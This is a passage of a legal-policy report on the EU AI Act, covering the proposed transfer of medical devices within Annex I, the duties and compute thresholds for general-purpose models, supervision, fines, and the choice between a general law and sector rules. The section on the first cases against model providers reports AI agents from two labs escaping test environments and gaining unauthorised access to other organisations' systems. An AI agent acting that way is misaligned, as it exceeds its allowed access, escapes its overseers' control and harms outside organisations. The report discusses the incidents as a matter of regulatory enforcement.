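DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal had left out medical technology. The Commission had already proposed moving the EU's two laws on medical devices and in vitro diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as part of a reform of those laws published on 16 December 2025 (COM(2025) 1023). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the reform's most discussed changes, which include looser classification of some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification and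 more predictable timelines at notified bodies.

The industry mainly argues that Europe is already losing new devices to other markets. According to DIGITALEUROPE, 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small firms or scale-ups, and the EU is no longer where companies launch devices first. Interviews by Kilian and colleagues offer some support for this argument, as healthcare AI companies reported that inconsistent rules already delay their entry into the EU and make the United States more attractive. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at an industry conference in Barcelona in November 2026 also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

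The AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the delays that companies reported in 2025. They could make those delays worse, especially if too few notified bodies can assess AI. But much of the existing delay must come from medical device law itself, which the rest of the reform addresses more directly than a change to Annex I would.

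For patients, the terms of the move matter more than the move itself. If the legislators treat devices like machinery, the Commission will have a deadline and a list of AI requirements to carry over. The maker of the imaging software would still have to check whether the software misses more tumours in women. If they treat devices like cars, equivalent requirements could come much later. Patients would still have some protection in the meantime, because medical device law requires evidence that a product is safe and works as intended. But good average results can hide a high error rate in a smaller group, the kind of problem that Article 10 is meant to reveal.

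The reform has not yet become law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on it in December. Parliament's health committee has since presented its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Parliament cannot move medical devices out of Section A unless the Council also agrees. In April the Council's members rejected a transfer of every sector, but they later accepted one for machinery, so they could still accept one for medical devices.

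Until the two institutions agree, manufacturers have to prepare for direct requirements under the AI Act that may never apply to them. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which duties to limit for medical devices under Article 2(13), and this work will be wasted if devices then move to Section B. The dispute could also return for toys, lifts and the other products in Section A when the Commission revises the New Legislative Framework, since DIGITALEUROPE has promised to work for further simplification.

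## General-purpose models and who enforces the Act

Most of the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which a large language model lacks until someone builds it into a product or gives it a task. The legislators therefore wrote separate rules for such models in Chapter V and gave the Commission, not the member states, the power to enforce them.

### Why models have their own chapter

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface (recital 97 of the text from the Council of the EU). Suppose the Canadian company builds its CV-screening tool on another company's language model. Under rules based only on use, the Canadian company would be responsible for the whole tool, although only the model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model. If the model rates CVs with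 foreign names lower, every company that builds on it would have to discover this alone.

Some dangers also don't depend on a listed use. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is as dangerous in a tutoring app as in a customer service chatbot. Treating every capable model as high-risk would not have solved the problem, because many of the high-risk requirements depend on a system's purpose. For example, nobody can judge whether a model's accuracy is "appropriate", as the Act requires, without knowing what people will use it for.

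Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative criterion based on the amount of computation used to train the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the threshold is 10²³ floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess is therefore not general-purpose, however much computing power its developer used.

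### Duties for every model provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties
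- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors and publishers who have reserved their rights
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. Anyone can then examine the model, so there is less need for documentation. But published weights reveal little about the training data, which may be why the duties on copyright and the public summary still apply.

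The Canadian company can learn from the developer's documentation that the model is weaker in Dutch than in English, but the company still has to test how the model ranks Dutch applicants.

If the company retrains the model on past hiring decisions, it could in theory become the provider of a new model, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional cases. The guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the compute used for the original model, which very few companies adapting a model for recruitment would reach.

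### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from such models, for example if they make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks.

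A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicative threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (mainly the weights) multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

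- If the developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.
- If the developer uses 20 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

Suppose one AI chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs €2.50 an hour. The larger training run then takes 8.3 million chip-hours, or about ten weeks on 5,000 chips, and costs around €21 million. This fits the estimate of "tens of millions of Euros" in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Reaching 10²³ operations on the same chips would cost only about €170,000, so the basic duties affect many more companies.

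The count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. The smaller model in the example could therefore still cross the threshold after its main training run.

A developer can calculate compute before training starts, which is a big advantage of using it as a measure. Article 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. Capabilities are harder to know in advance. The legislators acknowledged, in a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, that people may understand them better only once a model is on the market.

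But compute is a crude proxy for danger. A developer with better algorithms or data can build a more capable model with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Some models also perform much better when they reason for longer, but calculations made during use do not count towards the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including some that are far less capable than the leading ones.

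The Act has ways to correct both errors. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. But these corrections require a separate decision for each model, so neither is a good substitute for an up-to-date threshold. The Commission must change the figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contained the original 10²⁵.

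### The Code of Practice

Chapter V is as general as the high-risk requirements and does not specify, for instance, how thoroughly a provider must test a model or when a remaining risk is too large. There are no harmonised standards for models yet, so the details come from a voluntary code that independent experts drew up with companies, academics and civil society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all model providers, while the safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

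Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's September 2026 list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

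Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties as those that do. They must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission assesses their evidence. Signatories can instead show that they follow the code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have found adequate for this purpose.

Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, because Article 53(4) reserves this for harmonised standards. A provider that follows the code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that the provider's tests were insufficient. The code also offers some protection, because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

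This limited effect is defensible. National standards bodies vote on a standard and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, but the code went through neither step. The European Parliament and Council referred to the codes' limited legal effect in the recitals to the 2026 amendment, which removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The drawback is that signatories may invest heavily in following the code without knowing whether that will be enough.

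### Who supervises which system

National authorities supervise most AI systems. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority, at least one authority to oversee notified bodies, and a single point of contact. Many member states were late. The legislators gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but did not say how many states had missed the deadline.

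A count of designated authorities would also overstate how many can enforce the Act. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Hiring people who can examine a CV-screening tool, for example, may take years longer than designating the authority.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 75, it is also the only supervisor of two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment extended this to companies in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by selling its chatbot through a subsidiary. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

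National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system even if a company builds them on its own model. These are systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure, systems that assist judges, and systems provided by police and border authorities. Systems provided by financial institutions are also included if they are connected with the institutions' financial services.

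| Example | Main supervisor under the Act |
|---|---|
| A large language model | AI Office |
| A chatbot that the model's developer builds on it | AI Office |
| A CV-screening tool that the Canadian company builds on somebody else's model | National authority |
| A CV-screening tool that the model's own developer sells to a Dutch employer | AI Office for the developer, Dutch authority for the employer |
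| A program for controlling a power grid, from the model's developer | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system, built on the bank's own model | National financial supervisor |
| A social network's own chatbot, if the network is very large | AI Office |
| An AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The fourth example shows the main weakness of this division. If recruiters reject good applicants because they trust the ranking too much, the cause may be the developer's design or the employer's poor training of its recruiters. The AI Office can investigate only the developer and the Dutch authority only the employer, so they would have to cooperate to find the cause.

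A similar split can occur on platforms. If a very large social network adds another company's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider. As Article 75 is worded, a national authority would supervise the network as the deployer, unless the network offers the chatbot under its own name and so becomes its provider.

### Powers of the authorities

A national market surveillance authority can demand documents and data, examine a system and order its provider to correct or withdraw it. The authority can also obtain the source code under certain conditions. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority.

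Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents produced under the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. An equality body investigating the CV-screening tool therefore depends on how quickly that authority acts, although it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

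The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a court's permission where national law requires it. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. The AI Office can also force a company to cooperate by imposing penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

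For models, the AI Office relies on requests for information and on its own evaluations. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This includes all the access the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The Office can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation after a check for business ties with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

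If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

These powers are strong on paper, but Chapter V's enforcement rules do not allow searches of a model developer's offices. The inspection powers concern AI systems and only cover premises in the EU, while companies develop many of the leading models in the United States. The AI Office's best leverage over these companies is their access to the European market.

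### Fines by type of breach

The Act sets maximum fines as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table combines the general rules, as reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, with the rules for general-purpose models in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% |
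| Breaking most other rules for AI systems, such as the high-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or refusing information or access to a model | €15 million or 3% |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion. For breaches concerning AI systems, fines on small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for breaking the transparency rules.

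The 2026 amendment gave small mid-caps the same relief, but not for banned practices. A small company with a turnover of €40 million can therefore be fined at most €2.8 million for a banned practice, whereas a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover. Article 101 has no special limit for small companies, so a start-up that provides a general-purpose model could in theory be fined €15 million. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and can impose them only for intentional or negligent breaches.

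### The first cases against model providers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office discussed risk assessments with providers in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Office still prefers these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), published on the law firm page WSGR Data Advisor, the powers that took effect in August 2026 also cover banned practices.

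In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies disclosed the incidents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into them. The AI Office had found the disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

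On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had therefore neither opened proceedings nor accused either company of breaking the Act.

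### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during tests. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not a general-purpose AI model, so nobody can have duties as its provider. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers raised doubts about the Act's reach as soon as the requests became public.

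The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before release, as soon as a developer knows a model will reach the threshold. These provisions would have little effect if Chapter V applied only from launch. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

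The companies could answer that "development" means further work on a model already on sale, such as an update. That reading would reconcile Article 55 with the definition, but it fits less well with the notification duty, which would be of little use if providers only had to think about a model's risks after releasing it.

Recital 97 supports both sides. The legislators wrote that the duties should apply once a model is on the market, and they excluded models used before then for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. But they also wrote that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". They exempted purely internal use only if it is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. If an agent reached personal data on another organisation's servers, the Commission could argue that the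 internal use affected people's rights.

Another argument for the Commission, that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, is weaker than it looks. Article 3 defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's systems has certainly reached the real world, but its escape does not fit that definition.

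How the Act applies may depend on the facts as much as on the wording. The exclusion for activities before release would not cover a company testing a model it had already released in the EU. The Commission has also asked whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU. Damage to such organisations would make it easier to show an effect on the Union, which the Act's definition of systemic risk requires.

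There are also good policy arguments for both a narrow and a broad exemption. A broad exemption would let a company run its most powerful models internally for months without any duties under Chapter V, even if they could harm outsiders. Criminal and cybersecurity law would still apply, but these mostly deal with damage after it happens. Under a very narrow exemption, companies might test less or report fewer accidents. That would be counterproductive, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing and the Commission learned of these incidents from the companies.

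The Commission's reading is more convincing for a model that a company is preparing for release, since the rules on notification and development risks seem to be written for this situation. For a model that exists only for research, the Commission's reading is very hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 3(63). Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and that could take years.

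The Commission may not need to win this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other advanced models in the EU, and the Commission could examine whether their security and risk management for those models are adequate. If either company has since released a model that was involved in an incident, the Commission could ask whether the risk assessment before release took the incident into account. The topics that Virkkunen listed would fit such a case. Such a case would be legally safer, but it would leave open whether the Act covers the tests themselves.

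### One European supervisor or 27 national ones

The case for central supervision is strongest for models. Only a few companies develop the most advanced ones, and they sell them throughout the EU. If every member state evaluated the same model, 27 authorities would compete for the same few experts and might reach different conclusions. The legislators used similar reasoning when they extended the AI Office's powers over systems in 2026. Investigating a chatbot often involves the same questions as investigating the model behind it, so it makes sense for one authority to do both.

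For most other systems, national authorities are better placed to enforce the Act. A Dutch inspector knows Dutch labour law, can read the CVs and can visit the employer. Many problems with high-risk systems also arise from how a particular school, employer or benefits office uses them, and officials in Brussels would struggle to see this.

Because the AI Office's powers are exclusive, a national authority cannot take over a case if the AI Office takes no action against a chatbot that it supervises. The authority can submit a reasoned request for action. The AI Office must then state within four months whether it will act and, if not, why, but it does not have to investigate.

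The AI Office is also less independent than Article 70 requires national authorities to be, which is to act independently, impartially and without bias. The Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade agreements with the countries where many model providers are based. Political considerations could therefore affect its decisions, or at least appear to. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase its fines, but this is little help when the complaint is that the Office has failed to act.

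The AI Office's resources may matter even more. Besides supervising models and its share of AI systems, the Office has to prepare templates and coordinate codes of practice, and it may run a test environment for companies. The 2026 amendment also made it responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises, although notified bodies will carry these out. Its workload will grow again in December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

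The amendment provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office and, in the recitals, enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It sets no budget or number of posts, and neither provision affects the EU's normal budget procedure. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company only after finding that the company has broken the rules on AI systems. The fines it imposes on such companies go into the general EU budget.

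The AI Office can add to its resources by hiring outside experts or asking national authorities to carry out inspections. The second option works only if those authorities have staff to spare, and many of them started late. Central supervision reduces the duplication of expertise, but member states still need capable authorities.

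## One general law or separate rules for each sector

Supervising AI requires knowledge of the technology and of the setting where people use it, such as a bank or a classroom. A general AI law starts from the technology, while sector laws start from the setting. The Commission compared the two approaches before it proposed the AI Act.

### What the Commission compared in 2021

The comparison is in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), which came out on the same day as the draft law. It covers these options:

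- Option 1: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- Option 2: separate rules for particular uses, in new or existing sector laws
- Option 3: one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI
- Option 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- Option 4: one law with the same requirements for all AI.

The Commission compared each option with a scenario in which the EU passed no new AI legislation. It assessed how far each option would make AI safe and compatible with fundamental rights, give companies legal certainty, improve enforcement and prevent the single market from fragmenting. It also considered cost, proportionality and consistency with other EU policies.

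| | Label (1) | Sector by sector (2) | High-risk AI, with codes (3+) | All AI (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | No better | Partly better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | No better | Partly better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | No better | Partly better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Much better | Better, but perhaps with fewer systems on sale |
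| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fits other EU policies | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest estimate of companies' costs in 2025 | Up to €3 billion | None given | €100–500 million for the binding part | About €3 billion |

Option 3 had the same ratings as option 3+, except for a slightly lower one on the single market.

The Commission chose option 3+. It expected sector laws to help only with the uses they covered, and thought legislators would often act only after concerns had emerged. The laws might also define AI differently, and a system that fell under two of them could face inconsistent duties. Option 4 would have covered too much. The provider of a spam filter would have spent the equivalent of 4–5% of its development costs on compliance, just like the provider of a recruitment tool, although few people worry about trusting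 a spam filter.

The assessment supports sector laws (option 2) more than the final choice suggests. The Commission accepted that rules tailored to one use would probably limit the risks of that use better than a general framework would. It also thought sector laws would work well for health, which already had a well-developed regulatory system. Medical technology companies now make much the same argument for moving their products to Section B.

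The Commission also compared its preferred law with a weak version of sector-specific rules. This version, option 2, had no shared definition of AI, no common requirements and no platform through which authorities could cooperate. Much of its low rating comes from this lack of coordination, which sector laws can avoid. The EU could have agreed on common definitions and principles and then adapted each sector's law to them, but the Commission did not assess such a design.

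The comparison also does not show that one general law is cheaper. The Commission said it could not estimate the cost of option 2 because it would depend on what each sector law required. It still rated the option as cost-effective because it assumed that legislators would impose significant costs only where the benefits justified them.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), that version concentrated on the legal form of the options, did not present a complete set of options and did not explain why it discarded some. The Board accepted a revised version in early 2021 but still doubted the cost figures. The Board's tables list the main benefit, fewer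 risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable". The choice of a general law was therefore a reasoned judgement with little quantitative support.

### The case for a general law

The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) compares the EU's approach with China's and explains what a general law can do. AI has many uses, but its risks often involve the same themes of transparency, robustness and accountability. A general law lets a government concentrate its limited resources on these themes and gives companies predictable rules. It can also close gaps left when overworked sector regulators lack the capacity to deal with a new technology.

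Companies that supply several sectors gain the most from a single general law. A developer that sells the same face-matching program to an airport, a bank and an exam provider can use the same definition of AI and much of the same documentation for all three, which the Commission called "inexpensive and reusable compliance procedures". With separate sector laws, it might have to prove the same thing in three ways.

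The Commission also argued that a general law would protect the single market. If the EU regulated only a few uses, some member states might adopt their own general AI laws to cover the rest. In a related point, the Council of the European Union warned in April 2026 that moving products out of the Act would fragment the law. The risk of separate national laws is a good reason to legislate at EU level, but it supports a general law only if the EU would otherwise leave important uses unregulated. An EU law on recruitment software, for example, would prevent 27 national ones just as well as a general law would.

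General-purpose models have strengthened the case for one general law since 2021. A language model belongs to no sector, so under purely sectoral rules no regulator would be the obvious one to examine whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the EU could have dealt with such models in a separate law, so their existence does not show that lifts and recruitment software need the same rules.

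### The case for sector rules

The case for separate rules starts from how varied AI is. Coglianese (2023) points out in *Regulating Machine Learning* that hospitals use machine learning to detect cancer, airlines to fly aircraft and political campaigns to place adverts. The same type of model can also do different jobs within one company. Meta, for example, can use image classifiers to flag harmful posts or to choose what people see.

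Coglianese argues that algorithms are only mathematical constructs until somebody uses them in a way that affects people. The US road safety agency regulates car parts because of what they do in a car, and regulators should treat algorithms the same way. Supervising automated share trading takes expertise in financial markets and supervising a diagnostic program takes medical expertise, so no single AI agency could have all the knowledge it would need.

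The road safety agency shows that a sector regulator can act without an AI law. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. In February 2023 Tesla announced a recall of 362,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system.

However, Coglianese mainly argues against a single AI regulator, which the EU has not created. Product authorities supervise AI in lifts, and financial supervisors oversee credit scoring by banks. The argument about expertise is therefore a stronger objection to the Act's common requirements than to its system of supervision.

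*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which the Council of Europe first published in 2018, does object to common requirements. It argues that nobody can assess the fairness of AI decisions in the abstract, because each sector's rules have their own rationale. An insurer, for instance, groups customers by risk as part of its normal business. A criminal court that did the same would punish people for what others like them had done. Legislators should therefore ask three questions about each sector:

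1. Which rules apply, and what are they for?
2. How do people use AI there, or how could they, and what are the risks?
3. Does AI undermine the purpose of the rules enough to justify changing them?

German industry groups made a more practical objection to the 2021 proposal, according to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021). They argued that AI is usually a small part of a larger product, and that separate rules for that part could cause disputes over responsibility. The German AI Association preferred to adapt the existing rules for each use where necessary. Bitkom, which represents digital companies, considered even a broader law on "algorithmic systems" impracticable. The concern about duplication was reasonable, as the later dispute over machinery showed. But sector laws do not prevent disputes over responsibility either, since a developer and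 a hospital can blame each other under any law when the hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour.

### Do AI risks have enough in common?

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) describes the general approach as assuming that AI systems are homogeneous. This description fits the AI Act as a whole poorly, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on most systems, and whether a system faces more depends largely on its use. It fits the high-risk class better, since an exam-marking program and a border-control system in that class have to meet the same seven requirements.

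A general law can require records, tests and human oversight both for programs that read medical scans and for those that detect cheating, but it cannot specify how many mistakes are acceptable in each case. A radiologist may find a program useful even if it wrongly flags one scan in 20 for a second look, but it would be unacceptable for a university to use a program that wrongly accuses one student in 20 of cheating.

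A general law therefore needs more specific rules beneath it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes sector "profiles" that add to the general standards. A profile for clinical decision support, for instance, would use the general methods for testing and risk management but add medical metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. Providers would have to show that they met both sets of requirements, and authorities would have to understand both. If authorities did not cooperate, each might assume that another was checking a particular safeguard.

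The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, prefers a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that this approach is not enough for robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. The Joint Research Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for practical use, which is hard to achieve with a short list. The paper concludes that neither the existing nor the planned robustness standards seem to meet the Commission's request.

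Profiles are easiest to write where experts already agree on how to measure success, such as through clinical trials in medicine or crash tests for cars. There is no comparable established way to judge whether software has ranked job applicants fairly, so providers of recruitment tools may have to rely on the general layer alone, even though they probably need more specific guidance than medical companies do.

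Sectors also differ in how they weigh risks against benefits. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by the benefit to patients. A model that finds more tumours than other models might be acceptable even if doctors cannot see how it reaches its results. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not explicitly provide for this comparison. In 2021 the Commission expected these requirements to apply within medical device law's overall assessment of risks and benefits, but it is unclear how much opacity a greater benefit could justify.

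In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) analyses how sector-specific legislation should complement the Act to avoid inconsistencies and over-regulation. Medicine is a good candidate for such legislation because the patients who bear the risk also receive the benefit. In recruitment, which is a poor candidate, faster screening mainly benefits the employer, while applicants bear the risk of unfair rejection. Sector rules that let employers offset that benefit against the risk could weaken the protection of applicants.

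### Recruitment, education and other fields without a product regulator

Authorities and notified bodies checked lifts long before lifts contained AI, but no comparable system existed for recruitment software or exam-marking programs. A sectoral approach would have needed a new law, or a new part of an existing one, for each of these software uses.

Narrow laws on AI are possible. The Commission's impact assessment mentioned a New York City Council proposal to regulate automated hiring tools. The city adopted the law in 2021, and it requires employers to have an independent auditor test such tools for bias. The AI Act requires no outside audit of the same tools, so the narrow law is stricter in this respect.

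The EU has also regulated AI at work through its 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people such as couriers who get their jobs through an app. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account, and platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states. Sector rules like these can be precise and strict, but they protect only the people legislators had in mind, so the directive does not protect a warehouse employee whose ordinary employer uses similar software.

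Equality bodies can already investigate discrimination in recruitment and education, and data protection authorities can examine how a school or employer uses personal data. Supporters of sector rules can cite these regulators, but both enforce laws that apply across nearly all sectors, so relying on them means replacing one horizontal law with two others. They also tend to act after a complaint, whereas the AI Act requires a provider to test its software before selling it.

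Sector regulators may also lack technical expertise. A ministry of education may know a great deal about exams but have no staff who can evaluate an AI model. The Carnegie Endowment warns that companies will outmatch sector regulators that lack technical and financial resources. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written from the perspective of a technology regulator, suggests that each sector decide which activities need binding rules, while a shared technology authority supplies the scarce expertise to check the systems. This could work well for a ministry that wants to regulate exam software, but it would achieve nothing if the ministry never acted. That risk is the main reason for listing such uses in a general law.

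### Which design adapts faster?

In 2021 the Commission expected the sectoral approach to be slow because legislators would have to change so many laws. Experience with the products in Section B supports this. The laws on cars and aircraft still lacked the AI Act's requirements in July 2026, two years after the Act became law. But the Act itself took more than three years to negotiate, and its standards are late.

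Once a general law exists, legislators can change the rules for many sectors at once. The 2026 amendment did so in about eight months. But a dispute about one sector can also delay changes that others need. Providers of recruitment software nearly lost their postponement because of the argument over machinery.

ITIF's *The One Big Problem Washington Faces on AI* (2023) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who argued that the United States should keep its sector-specific approach if it wants flexible and adaptable rules. Omaar was talking about federal agencies, many of which can write binding rules themselves, whereas EU market surveillance authorities mostly enforce rules written by others. Updating a sector law in the EU usually takes new legislation or an act by the Commission, so a sector-specific approach there would lose much of the speed it has in the United States.

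Rules that an agency can introduce quickly are also easier to reverse. The Carnegie Endowment cites the requirements for explaining algorithmic credit decisions, which changed between the Trump and Biden administrations. A bank would struggle to design software for rules that could change after every election.

The AI Act can also adapt without an amendment because much of its wording, such as "appropriate" accuracy, is general. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes it harder to know how the law applies to complex technology and innovative uses. The standards and guidance that explain the wording will need updating, even if the wording stays the same for years.

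In a survey of experts on European AI policy reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. They were divided on whether the Act's risk-based approach would be future-proof: 34% considered this likely or very likely, 24% unlikely or very unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale. When asked what would keep the Act flexible, they ranked enforcement resources first and the risk-based approach only joint third.

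The experts also leaned towards updating sector laws instead of introducing new AI-specific ones, with 68% choosing "agree" or the neutral answer. This is weak evidence for a sectoral system, because only about 19 people answered and the question was about what the EU should do next, when the AI Act already existed. Someone could support the Act and still think the EU should update health or transport law next.

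### How comprehensive is the Act?

Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, called the 2021 proposal the world's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI. That description fits the range of sectors the Act covers, but it fits less well if "comprehensive" means addressing every serious harm from AI, even leaving aside the exclusions for military, national security and personal use.

The Act covers police and migration authorities, but several safeguards, such as the two-person check on biometric matches, are weaker for them. Their high-risk systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The 2024 text also gave existing AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

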